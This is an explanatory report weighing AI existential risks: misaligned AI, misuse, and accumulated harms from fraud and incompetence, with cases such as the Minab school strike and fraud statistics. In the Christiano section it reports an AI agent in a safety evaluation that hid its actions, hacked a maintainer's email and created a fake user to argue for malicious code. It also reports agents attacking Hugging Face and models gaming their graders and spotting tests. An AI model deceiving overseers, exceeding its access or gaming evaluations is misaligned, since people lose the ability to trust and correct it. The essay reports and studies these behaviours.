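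The other argument is that the owner's intentions hardly matter if nobody can steer the system. Suppose a dictator and a children's charity each own a copy of the same uncontrollable superintelligence. Neither will be able to carry out its plans. Stopping the dictator from getting his copy would be pointless while the charity runs its own. On this view, misuse becomes the main problem only if alignment turns out to be easy.

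The problem with the second argument is that steering is a matter of degree. Current systems follow instructions well enough to be useful to criminals, but they still sometimes do things nobody asked for. A future system might follow a terrorist's instructions faithfully for months and go wrong only in rare circumstances its developers never tested. The owner's intentions would then matter a great deal most of the time, but not in the rare cases where the system did the most damage.

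The first argument is sound for extinction, but it does not cover smaller disasters. Amodei asks readers to suppose that developers have solved alignment and that anyone can rent a genius-level AI that obeys them. People who know how to make a biological weapon usually have careers and a lot to lose, and he fears that obedient AI will give their skill to people who want to kill at random. In January he believed that models were probably nearing the point where, without safeguards, they could guide someone with a science degree outside biology through the whole process of making such a weapon. He thinks millions of people could die.

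An attack like that would need neither superintelligence nor misalignment. It would be a catastrophe, but humanity could recover from it. So misaligned AI is not the main near-term danger at every scale, but it could still be the main extinction risk. Amodei's example of misuse that might end all life is mirror life, organisms whose molecules are mirror images of the normal ones and which nothing on Earth might be able to digest. Even this example supports the claim about extinction, because he says an AI would have to be far more capable than any current model to help someone create mirror life.

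A permanent dictatorship, which also counts as an existential catastrophe, is a harder case. Rulers have always depended on soldiers and police who might refuse an order, and Amodei fears that AI will remove that limit. A regime would need powerful AI for this, so misalignment would be a danger at the same time, as the first argument holds. But the regime would also need its AI to obey, so better alignment would make the outcome worse, which is the conflict that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung identified.

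Some people who use these arguments don't want to rank the two dangers. They say that if either could end civilisation, it hardly matters which is worse, because there would be no chance to correct the spending afterwards. That argument holds as long as there is enough money and talent to address both.

### Christiano's warning

Christiano opened his three Hinton Lectures, which began in Toronto on 9 November 2026, by announcing "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". According to Wells's *Driverless* (2026), he meant that AI systems pursuing goals would control Earth as humans do now, and anyone who wanted to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Christiano thought it reasonably likely that many people would die during the takeover or soon after. Even if they survived, he said, a takeover would end human self-determination.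 He puts the chance of a takeover at roughly even if developers build as fast as they can.

His basic reason is that scoring well is not the same as helping people. As Field reports it, training rewards systems for high scores, and they are learning to game the grading. His example was a Claude agent in a safety evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute. The agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, to complete its task, and a human maintainer stood in its way. It tried to hide what it had done, hacked the maintainer's email and created a second agent that posed as a satisfied user to argue for the code. When he joined OpenAI's board, he had written that reinforcement learning (training by reward) could, in theory, lead agents to undermine human control, seek power and cover their tracks. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI新董事严厉警告* (2026), a Chinese news report,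 he added that recent incidents suggest the possibility is more than theoretical.

The case shows an agent treating a person as an obstacle and deceiving him, a small-scale example of what the argument about power and resources predicts. It does not show that the agent had an aim that would outlast the task, since an agent that lies to finish its assignment might well stop when the assignment is over.

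The short timetable comes from the speed at which AI is improving. Christiano told Patel there was perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if the industry does not slow down. He expects AI to do more and more AI research, with each generation helping to produce the next one faster. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that hundreds of mathematical results from OpenAI and Anthropic systems in about a month helped change his mind.

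He also doubts that anyone could stop in time. If an American company paused because its models looked dangerous, a rival state could steal the models or the methods behind them and carry on. He said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to extract most of their work on algorithms. He wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they have fixed their security, which he thinks could take six to 12 months, and he admits that few people agree with him. This argument doesn't depend on theories about machine motives, and it applies equally to misuse, because a thief who steals a model gets all of its capabilities.

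Christiano is a leading expert on training by reward, so his view deserves more weight than a columnist's, but it is still a judgement. Someone could accept everything he says about training and still think the danger is not near, because they expect superintelligence to take fifteen years.

### Amodei's forecast and his list of risks

When Amodei called for slower development in September 2026, both of his reasons concerned control of AI rather than misuse. The first was that AI's growing ability to build its own successors had made progress drastically faster since about the summer, and he feared it would outrun people's ability to understand the results. The second was the attack on Hugging Face. He wrote that the agents had acted like a fanatical collective, with some sacrificing themselves for the success of the group.

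They did little damage. But he worries that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned and more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers under one controller. He thinks this could cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and that worse could follow if AI grows more powerful without the necessary guardrails.

The forecast extrapolates from one incident, along with milder ones at other companies including Anthropic, by assuming that capability rises while misalignment stays the same. The rise in capability is the safer assumption. Misalignment might not stay the same, because every developer has had strong reasons since July to reduce or at least contain it. The forecast also leaves out the defenders. In January Amodei saw at least some hope that defence could keep up with AI attacks in cybersecurity, which was one reason he worried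 about it less than biology. And since he predicts what a swarm could be capable of, not what one will do, an internet without major disruption in September 2027 would not prove him wrong. He describes a very expensive catastrophe from which people would recover. His forecast is a good argument for containing agents better during tests, but a much weaker one for expecting extinction.

People sometimes cite Amodei as if he had placed misalignment above every other danger. His January essay does not do that. He imagines a country of 50 million geniuses appearing in a data centre and lists what a national security adviser should worry about:

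1. The country might have hostile aims of its own.
2. Terrorists might use its citizens to cause destruction.
3. A dictator or a company might use it to seize power.
4. It might wreck the economy by competing peacefully.
5. The pace of change might destabilise society in ways nobody foresees.

The numbers reflect the order of his explanation. For example, he introduces terrorism by asking readers to suppose that the problem of hostile aims no longer exists. He does compare the two kinds of misuse, and says he is probably much more worried about powerful actors seizing control than about small groups causing destruction. Among those actors, he puts the Chinese Communist Party first, followed by democracies with advanced AI, undemocratic states with large data centres, and then AI companies, which he finds it "somewhat awkward" to include. He calls misalignment a real risk but rejects the idea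 that it is probable from first principles, and he thinks humanity's odds are good if people act carefully.

By September, Amodei was more alarmed. In January he had called it untenable to slow AI substantially, and had said that much stronger action would need stronger evidence of concrete danger. Faster progress and the Hugging Face attack apparently supplied some of that evidence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still opposes a pause, but he proposes laws that would include limits on how fast AI can improve itself. He also objects to treating the odds of disaster as fixed. Whether a criminal can misuse a model depends on the safeguards its developer installs, and whether people lose control of it depends on how carefully the developer trains and inspects it. If so, neither danger is fixed, and a year of serious work on one of them could change which is larger.

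### The sceptics

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for work on neural networks, has "zero concerns" about the recent incidents. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that they were entirely preventable. In his view, the agents did exactly what their developers asked, and the sandboxes meant to contain them were leaky and badly designed. He has a good point about the sandboxes. But the agents attacked Hugging Face in pursuit of a score, so his description of them is close to the first step of the argument he rejects.

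This position rests on the view that AI is a designed product and does what its designers make it do. Amodei takes LeCun to believe that an AI has no more source of dangerous impulses than a robot vacuum cleaner does. According to a Korean news report, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026), LeCun said in Seoul in October that developing AI with proper safety standards is safer than building jet aircraft. Aircraft became safe because engineers know what each part is for and investigators study every crash. Developers know much less about the parts of a neural network, and the other camp fears a disaster that no one would survive to investigate. But AI agents have already had some small accidents, which developers can study.

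LeCun also told his audience in Seoul that AI evolves gradually, in many fields at once, so no superhuman system will suddenly appear and rule over people. If he is right, developers will have time to notice problems early. But AI that improves gradually could still reach the point where overseers can no longer check its work. He added that today's AI merely reproduces existing knowledge, except in mathematics and software. Those are large exceptions because AI research consists mostly of mathematics and software, so a system that is mediocre at everything else could still speed up the development of its successor.

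Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, calls superintelligence a science-fiction term. In *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, an interview with Cerf (2026), he described many of those who worry about it as naive 25-year-olds who have never built real products for real people. He said that when they resign, they know they will attract attention, and they keep their stock options. This description may fit some of them, but it fits Hinton and Christiano poorly.

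The more serious accusation is that company leaders have a commercial interest in warning about AI. A warning that a product might conquer the world also advertises how powerful it is, and rules that only rich companies can follow would keep out competitors. Gebru's charge of regulatory capture is one version of this accusation. In the September essay, Amodei gives critics some support by saying that coordinated pacing would let companies do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A leading company would give up little in a slowdown that preserved everyone's position.

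Other facts don't fit the accusation well. LeCun, who calls Amodei "deluded", also calls talk of AI killing everyone the worst marketing campaign imaginable. The AI transparency laws that Anthropic supported in California and New York exempt companies with revenue under $500 million a year, the opposite of what a firm trying to burden small rivals would want. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reports that Donald Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns, so the warnings did not please everyone a company might want to please.

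Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, makes a related complaint about Christiano, suggesting that someone who believed his own warning would be ripping the wires out of the walls instead of sitting on OpenAI's board. Christiano might answer that a board member who wants to slow the company down can do more by staying than by leaving. Outsiders distrust this reasoning because anyone who wants to stay could use it, but it isn't obviously wrong. A speaker's motives are a reason to check the claim against other sources, such as Hinton, who makes much the same claim as Amodei and runs no AI company.

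### Evidence that would count against each side

Waiting to see whether an AI takeover happens is a poor test of the risk. If one person puts the chance of a takeover within three years at 50% and another puts it at zero, three uneventful years would shift the odds between their views by only a factor of two, in favour of the second. Good results in safety tests don't settle much either, because a safe model and a misaligned model that can detect tests would both pass. When the results are bad, sceptics can always attribute them to the artificial test environment.

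The case that misaligned AI is the main danger would look considerably weaker if cheating and disobedience became rarer as models became more capable, including in situations the models treated as real. Researchers could also plant hidden aims in models and ask colleagues who don't know the aims to examine the models' internals. If the colleagues kept finding the aims, even in models that outperformed them at most things, the claim that people cannot correct a superior system would be much weaker. The case would also weaken if AI stopped getting better at AI research for a long time.

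If an agent did serious harm at a company that was properly using known methods of control, Kapoor and Narayanan's confidence in those methods would be hard to maintain. An advance in AI from roughly human ability to far beyond it within a few months would count against LeCun's view.

The view that misuse is the nearer danger assumes that lack of skill holds violent people back. Amodei thinks the best objection to his own fears about biological weapons is that most disturbed people may not have the patience for a process that takes months, even with an AI to guide them. If capable models without safeguards circulated freely for several years and nobody attempted a mass killing with them, the assumption would be doubtful. A single attack that killed thousands with the help of a model that followed its user's instructions and was no more capable than today's would settle that misuse is the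 nearer danger, at least for catastrophes.

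## The case that fraud and incompetence can become existential risks

In the two cases so far, the danger comes from a goal, either a terrorist's wish to kill people or an AI system's pursuit of an aim its makers never intended. The third case requires no such goal. On this view, AI lets dishonest or careless people sell, install and run the systems on which everyone depends, such as power grids, hospitals, banks and weapons. If enough of these fail, civilisation could suffer permanent damage that nobody wanted.

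AI can be dangerous without having aims of its own. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's argument for fearing autonomous AI concerns systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand how power would help them. Misuse requires only a capable system, because a human attacker can supply the plans. Fraud and incompetence require even less, because an untested program for sorting emergency patients can kill people without anyone planning harm.

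Nearly all the evidence is for the modest claim that fraud and carelessness leave society less able to survive some other disaster, such as a pandemic. Little of the evidence supports the bolder claim that they could bring civilisation down by themselves.

### Risks that add up

Writers on existential risk usually imagine a single catastrophic event. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this the decisive hypothesis and contrasts it with accumulative risk, in which smaller harms add up. Collapse still needs a trigger, but it may be a modest event that a healthier society would have survived. She compares this to climate change, in which each emission seems minor.

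Her scenario is set in 2040. Deepfakes have made sensible public debate nearly impossible, automation has removed almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and criminals break into household devices at will. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and governments are too busy with problems at home to help one another. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Even in this scenario, someone launches the cyberattack on purpose, so it supports the modest version of the claim better than the bold one.

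One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before and humanity carried on. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly Covid-19 turned from a local outbreak into a global emergency. That example shows how fast a crisis can spread, but not how long it will last, and world output was back above its 2019 level by 2021. Interconnection also lets countries help each other, as when vaccines from a few countries protected people in many others.

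*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) gives a more detailed account of how harms could combine. A polycrisis is a set of crises that interact to do more damage than the sum of what each would do alone. Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, assumes that no single power dominates the world at the start, that change stays slow enough for people to follow, and that no AI agent has insatiable goals. He claims that AI will cause several kinds of harm, that these will make one another much worse, and that the result could be an existential catastrophe.

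These risks interact mostly through harms that damage society's ability to deal with other harms. Unemployment and inequality can cause unrest, which weakens the state. A run of cyberattacks can use up the money and staff needed for the next emergency. Rich people, who hold much of the power to fix public services, may not notice them failing if they can pay for private hospitals and gated communities. Disinformation makes it harder to agree on what has gone wrong.

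This is plausible, and historians and economists have studied some of the links, especially between inequality and unrest. But Bales deliberately describes only how things could go wrong, much as NASA engineers list the ways a space mission could fail, and he mostly leaves out AI's benefits. His method gives a reason to study polycrises, but no estimate of how likely one is. He also admits that one harm can reduce others. A dramatic accident might lead to rules that prevent worse ones, as when regulators forced steamboat companies to become safer.

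The clearest account of where fraud fits comes from an older paper. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2018), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, complain that researchers concentrate on spectacular dangers and neglect the weaknesses that make them deadly. They borrow a formula from the study of natural disasters:

Existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

The hazard is the outside danger, such as an earthquake. Vulnerability is how easily the affected system breaks, and exposure is how far the danger can reach it. An earthquake is a serious risk only if weak buildings stand in an earthquake zone.

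Fraud and incompetence mostly increase vulnerability. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of a very severe pandemic this decade is 2%, and that such a pandemic would have a one in 10,000 chance of permanently wrecking civilisation if health agencies worked well. The overall risk is then two in a million. If fraud and neglect raise the second chance to one in 1,000, the overall risk becomes two in 100,000, which is ten times higher even though the disease is no more dangerous.

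The formula also shows why the bold version is harder to defend. Without a hazard there is no risk, however bad the institutions are. Liu and colleagues would answer that the hazard needn't be large. They say historical studies of collapse show that small shocks can destabilise an already fragile society. But those societies were regional, and other people took over the land. Nobody has seen a global society fail in this way, so extending those examples to the whole world is conjecture.

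### When buyers cannot check quality

Dishonest sellers can harm people who never deal with them. The economist George Akerlof explained how in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970). In his model, the quality of used cars is spread evenly between 0 and 2. A car of quality *x* is worth *x* to its owner and 1.5*x* to a buyer, so every car ought to change hands. But only the owner knows *x*. At a price *p*, only the owners of cars worth *p* or less will sell, and the average quality of those cars is *p*/2. On average, those cars are worth 1.5 × *p*/2, or 0.75*p*, to a buyer. This is always less than the price, so nobody buys a car.

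Real markets rarely vanish altogether, but Akerlof drew a general lesson about dishonesty. Cheats cost society more than they take from their customers, because they also drive honest firms out of business. Applied to AI, the argument runs as follows:

1. A hospital or power company can't easily tell how often an AI product will fail in unusual conditions.
2. Thorough testing takes time and money, and buyers can't see the difference it makes.
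3. A firm that skips the tests and invents an accuracy figure can sell sooner and for less.
4. Careful firms lose sales, so they either start cheating or leave the market.
5. Essential services come to depend on products that nobody has properly tested.

Akerlof later worked with another economist, Paul Romer, on why owners might ruin their own companies. *Looting* (1993) argues that ruining a firm pays whenever its owners can take more out of it today than it would be worth if they ran it honestly, and can leave its debts to somebody else. The owners then have no reason to care whether the firm's investments are sound. Their main example is the American savings and loan associations of the 1980s, whose deposits the government insured. Some owners made absurd property loans, reported large profits on paper and paid themselves accordingly. The losses were far greater than the looters' gains,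 and the loans fed a false boom that drew in honest builders. The crisis cost American taxpayers more than $120 billion.

Limited liability can leave other people to bear the worst losses an AI company causes, much as deposit insurance does with a bank's losses. A company worth $1 billion can lose at most $1 billion, even if its product does $100 billion of damage. An executive who sells his shares before the product fails may lose nothing.

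American authorities have already brought several cases over exaggerated claims about AI. In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission announced penalties totalling $400,000 against two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, for claiming to use AI in ways they did not. In April 2025 federal prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app that had raised more than $42 million. They alleged that its AI completed practically no purchases and that workers in the Philippines processed the orders manually.

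A November 2024 case is more relevant to the argument because it involved safety. The Federal Trade Commission accused Evolv, which sold AI-powered scanners for school entrances, of overstating how well they detected weapons. According to the complaint, one scanner missed a seven-inch knife that a student then used in a stabbing. Evolv settled the case.

The first three steps of the argument therefore do happen. The fourth, which would turn scattered frauds into a general decline, has much less support. The opposite happened in self-driving cars, where the cautious company leads and two less cautious ones dropped out. Crashes are public, so buyers and regulators could tell who was careful. Akerlof himself pointed out that guarantees, brand names and licences can keep sellers honest.

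Fraud lasts longest when a product is rarely put to a real test. British businessman James McCormick sold Iraq thousands of bomb detectors that contained no working electronics. An English court jailed him in 2013, but Iraqi guards were still using the devices in July 2016, when a bombing in Baghdad killed about 300 people and the prime minister ordered their removal. An AI system that looks for new diseases, rare cyberattacks or incoming missiles would also go for years without a real test, and it would be needed most in the worst emergencies. This seems to me the most worrying form of the argument about fraud, although it rests on an analogy.

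### When small errors spread

Disasters can also happen without cheating. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve stuck open, but a light on the control panel led the operators to think it had closed. They believed the reactor had too much cooling water, so they reduced the flow, and part of the core melted.

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that the fault lay in the system more than in the operators. Its parts affected one another in ways nobody could foresee, which he called complex interaction. Each failure led to the next too quickly for anyone to step in, which he called tight coupling. He thought any system with both properties would eventually have a serious accident, however careful its staff. Extra safety devices may not help, because they add more parts that can interact.

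AI can add to both problems. Kasirzadeh describes error cascades, in which one AI system's mistake becomes another's input, and feedback loops, in which the mistake comes back larger. AI also makes it more likely that many organisations will share the same fault. If ten hospitals use ten different scheduling systems, and each fails independently on one day in a hundred, the chance that all ten fail on the same day is one in a hundred billion billion. If all ten use the same system, they fail together on one day in a hundred. The average number of failures is the same, but when the shared system fails, none of the ten hospitals can take another's patients. Liu and colleagues make the same point about flaws in widely used computer chips and about the world's reliance on a few staple crops.

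Perrow's critics studied organisations, including aircraft carriers and air traffic control, that ran complex, tightly coupled systems with very few accidents. These organisations trained constantly, kept backups and encouraged staff to report mistakes. If the critics are right, disaster isn't inevitable, but a careless or dishonest operator would cut these safeguards.

In nuclear licensing, an error could enter a system before anyone switches it on. To get a licence for a reactor, engineers must explain what could fail and why the design would cope. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. In July, Microsoft and the Idaho National Laboratory, a government research centre, announced a project in which AI would draft engineering and safety reports and people would check and refine them. The AI Now Institute,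 a research group critical of large technology companies, warned in *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) that the push for speed and the use of generative AI could undermine nuclear safety.

The worry is reasonable because an engineer who writes a safety analysis has to think through the design, whereas someone who reviews a model's fluent draft may only check that nothing looks wrong. Several applicants using the same model might also overlook the same fault. But such an accident is still hypothetical, and the mistake would have to get past inspectors and physical safeguards. Humanity recovered even from Chernobyl, the worst reactor accident in history.

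### When nobody heeds a warning

AI could also make true warnings useless by adding many false ones. A warning is worth acting on if *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, where *p* is the chance that the warning is true, *L* is the loss that acting would prevent and *C* is the cost of acting. Suppose evacuating a town costs $1 million and would prevent $100 million of harm in a real emergency. The mayor should evacuate if more than one warning in 100 is true. If she gets ten warnings a year and one is real, she should act on all of them. If AI lets pranksters and fraudsters add 990 convincing fakes, only one in 1,000 is real, and her best choice is to ignore them all, including the real one.

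In practice she would call the weather service. The mechanism works only if people also lose their means of checking, as they do in Kasirzadeh's scenario for 2040. This could happen if people stopped trusting the authorities, which Liu and colleagues list among the things that undermine disaster relief. The evidence that AI is causing this is weak so far. Bales himself thinks disinformation campaigns have plausibly had little effect on election results, though he expects this could change.

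Fakes also give people an excuse to dismiss genuine evidence, which the legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call the liar's dividend. The excuse works even without a successful forgery, because everyone knows forgery is easy. Donald Trump used it in July 2026 about a missile strike on a school. That strike is also the best available test of how AI, haste and neglected warnings combine.

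### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern town of Minab. Airwars (2026), which records civilian deaths in war, identified 157 people killed, 123 of them children aged 13 or under. Iranian state media gave a higher total. By March a preliminary American military inquiry had found the United States responsible, according to The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026). Zhang's *Trump Shrugs Off Minab Strike That Killed Over 100 Children* (2026) reports that Trump nevertheless dismissed the evidence of American responsibility as "AI".

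The American forces were using Palantir's Maven Smart System, software that combines intelligence from many sources, suggests targets and helps to choose weapons. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that they struck more than 1,000 targets with its help in the first 24 hours. That is one every 86 seconds, although the United States had been compiling lists of Iranian targets for decades.

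How much AI contributed to the strike on the school is in dispute. The fullest account comes from Bloomberg, whose sources took part in the Pentagon's unpublished review. According to the summary in EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), military records still labelled the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Maven then included it among the sites it recommended for attack, and some staff trusted its recommendations too much. Maven had also cut the time spent on target lists from hours to minutes. Specialists in civilian harm never assessed the site, and Bloomberg linked this partly to staff cuts.

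Former military officials and others had earlier blamed people for the strike. They told Albergotti (2026), for *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, that analysts had missed public information about the school, as well as new walls and a separate entrance in satellite pictures. He thought AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake and that a simple internet search might have prevented it.

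The two accounts are more compatible than the headlines suggest. People left a false entry in a database, the software passed it on, and other people approved it. The accounts differ mainly on whether a slower process, in which people trusted the software less, would have caught the error, and the published evidence can't settle that. The retired general David Petraeus believes that a human made the final decision, but this is his own assessment. Even if he is right, that doesn't show how closely the person looked.

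An analyst had noticed changes at the site but recorded them in a separate tool that was not connected to the official targeting database, according to the Turkish outlet Harici. The targeting software also alerted staff to recheck old intelligence, but three sources told CNN that staff had ignored these alerts for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. Nobody had mistaken these genuine warnings for fakes, but acting on them would have taken time.

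Official findings would help to settle the matter, but by late November the Pentagon had still not published them. Egypt Independent reports that US Central Command received the results of an independent investigation in April, and that an official said the failures went back years and involved several layers. Human Rights Watch (2026) argues that even the preliminary findings rule out a blameless mistake, because armed forces must take all feasible precautions to protect civilians. The news site ProPublica reports that the Pentagon had been building a programme to protect civilians but dissolved it before the war.

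The Minab bombing is good evidence that old data, haste and misplaced trust can kill many people even when nobody intends to bomb a school. It doesn't support the argument about fraud, because nobody has shown that the software's makers lied about it. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want more AI, such as an automatic check of each target against public maps. Such a check might well have saved the school, which complicates the case against automation. Perrow would add that staff may come to rely on the check too.

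### What would make the damage permanent

Far fewer people died at Minab than would die in a catastrophe, and even a catastrophe is far from existential. Most frauds collapse when the money runs out or the product visibly fails. Hundreds of savings and loan associations went bankrupt, but American banking survived. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people, under governments that had no idea what caused it, and Europe recovered. So fraud and incompetence become existential risks only if something stops people from recovering.

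Nuclear war is the most direct possibility. American nuclear forces can launch on warning of an attack, and the warning systems can be wrong. Liu and colleagues say this danger is partly deliberate, because weapons with no chance of going off would deter nobody. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. An untested AI system could produce a similar false alarm or make one look more convincing. Commanders would have minutes to decide, under the same pressures as the staff who approved the Minab strike.

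False alarms have happened, and the AI-assisted report that wrongly placed nuclear components on a Chinese ship shows that AI can contribute to them. In both incidents, though, a person caught the error in time, and the claim that AI would defeat such checks is conjecture. A nuclear war would also have to do permanent damage to count as an existential catastrophe. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that famine after a full-scale nuclear war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people. That would leave nearly three billion, and nobody knows whether they could rebuild.

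A pandemic could also do more lasting damage if it struck a society whose institutions had already broken down. Bales notes that Covid-19 left health services in the United Kingdom with little spare capacity at peak times. He also points out that pathogens have escaped even from highly secure laboratories, so carelessness could cause a pandemic as well as weaken the response to it. There is good evidence that hospitals get overloaded and laboratories leak, but none that incompetent officials would turn a pandemic into the permanent end of civilisation, and the fact that civilisation survived the Black Death counts against it. The disease would probably have to be much worse than any natural one.

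The remaining possibility is misrule that nobody can end. Bales suggests that AI could concentrate wealth and weaken the institutions that might object, and that autonomous weapons and surveillance would then keep the rulers in place. Fraud and incompetence only help create the conditions for this. Someone still has to want power and be competent enough to keep it, so the risk comes largely from misuse.

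Bales describes another route that fits the original claim better, because nobody has to want the result. In this scenario, companies and governments hand over decisions to AI systems that do well on things that are easy to measure, such as economic output. Any organisation that refuses falls behind its competitors. Eventually AI makes most of the important decisions, people have lost the skills to take them back, and life gets worse in every way that nobody measured. Bales calls all his routes to existential catastrophe speculative.

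Institutions can defend a bad system for a long time. From 1999 the British Post Office used faulty accounting software called Horizon, which wrongly showed money missing from its branches. The Post Office insisted for years that the software was sound, and courts convicted more than 900 people who ran or worked in branches. Parliament quashed most of the convictions only in 2024. But the victims could appeal to newspapers, judges and members of parliament, and they eventually won. For such damage to become permanent, those checks would also have to fail, in every country at once.

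## How much harm have people done with AI so far?

Most of the deliberate harm that anyone has measured is theft of money or data. The figures vary widely in quality. Some are losses that victims reported to the authorities, and others are estimates or forecasts. The most vivid examples are single cases that investigators published because they were unusual.

### What fraud victims report

The most detailed official count comes from the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). People who complained to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center reported losing $20.9 billion in 2025, 26% more than the year before. The centre labelled 22,364 of about a million complaints as AI-related, and these accounted for $893 million, or 4.3% of the losses.

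The label means only that the complaint contains a reference to AI, so it depends on what victims noticed and wrote down. Someone fooled by a chatbot's fluent messages usually won't know that a machine wrote them. The FBI thinks many victims of investment fraud don't realise how far AI was involved. The label can also cover frauds committed without AI. It would include a man who put his savings into a fake fund that promised profits from AI trading, even if the swindlers used no AI themselves. The centre first used the label in 2025, so the figures can't show a trend yet.

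| Crime | All reported losses, 2025 | Losses in complaints that mention AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8.65 billion | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $3.05 billion | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Fake technical support | $2.13 billion | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and confidence fraud | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Impersonating officials | $798 million | $7 million | 0.9% |
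| Employment fraud | $363 million | $13 million | 3.5% |
| Ransomware | $32 million | none | 0% |

(The FBI's breakdown by crime leaves about a tenth of the AI-related losses unassigned, so some of these shares may be too low.)

Faked voices of relatives in distress cost victims a little over $5 million. Investment fraud cost them more than a hundred times as much.

In business email compromise, a criminal poses as a manager or supplier and gets a firm to redirect a payment. Losses rose from $2.95 billion in 2023 to $3.05 billion in 2025, a smaller rise than inflation. Language models can write such emails in seconds, in perfect English, but if that had transformed the crime, losses should have jumped. Reports of phishing, in which criminals send messages to trick people out of passwords and personal details, fell by about a third over the same two years. This is weaker evidence, because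 people may have stopped reporting such messages.

Investment fraud grew from $4.57 billion in 2023 to $8.65 billion in 2025. Most of it now involves cryptocurrency, and the FBI largely blames criminal enterprises in Southeast Asia that force trafficked people to run the scams. These gangs already had the cheap labour that AI is supposed to give fraudsters.

### Estimates from the police and from industry

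In August 2026 INTERPOL (2026), the international police organisation, announced that AI was enabling 55% of reported cybercrime in Africa. Its assessment draws on a survey of 36 countries. By comparison, only 2.2% of complaints to the FBI mention AI. The gap more likely comes from comparing an official assessment with a count of what victims wrote down than from criminals in Africa using AI twenty-five times as often as those who target Americans.

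In March INTERPOL (2026) had also called AI-enhanced fraud 4.5 times more profitable than traditional methods. The number matches one from Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, but the Chainalysis figure compares takings rather than profits. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Impersonation Fraud Drives Record $17bn in Crypto Losses*, Chainalysis found that scams with payment links to AI vendors took $3.2 million per operation, against $719,000 for those without. The company started from known scammers who had bought AI tools with cryptocurrency. Large, well-run gangs are more likely to buy such tools, so the ratio would be high even if the tools did nothing.

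The two police bodies also differ on how far automation has gone. INTERPOL described AI agents that can plan and carry out a complete fraud campaign by themselves. *The evolving threat landscape* (2026), from the European Union's police agency, Europol, still treats such agents as a developing driver of crime. Europol finds that fraudsters get plenty of help from simpler uses of AI, such as writing scripts for call-centre staff and running voice bots that pick out promising victims. It forecasts that agents will raise the threat to "unprecedented levels".

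The Global Anti-Scam Alliance's estimate of $442 billion a year worldwide, which people sometimes quote, covers all organised fraud and scams, whether or not the criminals used AI. INTERPOL warns that the cost of fraud is hard to estimate because so many victims stay silent, according to Help Net Security's *Global fraud losses climb to $442 billion*.

Financial losses are also a poor measure of the harm done by some of the worst crimes. Europol finds that offenders are producing more synthetic images of child sexual abuse, which make it harder for investigators to identify real victims. The FBI received 214 complaints in 2025 that involved both AI and crimes against children, with reported losses of less than $10,000.

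### How one deepfake fraud worked

The best-known deepfake fraud cost Arup, a London design and engineering firm, HK$200 million (US$25.6 million). An employee in its Hong Kong finance department received a message about a confidential transaction, apparently from head office. He was suspicious, but put his doubts aside after joining a video call with what looked and sounded like the chief financial officer and several colleagues (Fortune, 2024). Police told Hong Kong Free Press (2024) that everyone else on the call was an AI imitation based on public recordings.

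The employee made 15 transfers, averaging HK$13.3 million (US$1.7 million) each, using five Hong Kong banks. He discovered the fraud when he checked with head office. Checking before the first transfer would have stopped it. Police heard about it on 29 January 2024 and had made no arrests a week later.

This case is unusual because it gives some idea of what AI contributed. The message alone had made the employee suspicious, and the faces and voices overcame his suspicion. But fraudsters also steal large sums with ordinary emails. In April 2025 a city government in Oregon lost more than $6 million to an email fraud, and the FBI's description of the case mentions no AI. Luckily for the city, the FBI had already frozen an earlier payment into the same bank account, so the banks were on alert and recalled the money.

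Arup lost about 85% as much as all the victims combined in the 135 complaints of business email compromise that mentioned AI in 2025. With so few cases, the annual total can nearly double or halve depending on whether one company reports a large loss.

### What Anthropic found among its own users

Much of the evidence about how hackers and governments misuse AI comes from the companies whose models they use. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. They fall into seven areas: hacking, influence campaigns, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation, which means copying a model by training another one on its answers.

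Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable or new, and warns that they aren't typical. It also sees only what people do with its own models, and it has a commercial interest in the subject. For example, the seven Chinese AI developers it accuses of distillation are its competitors.

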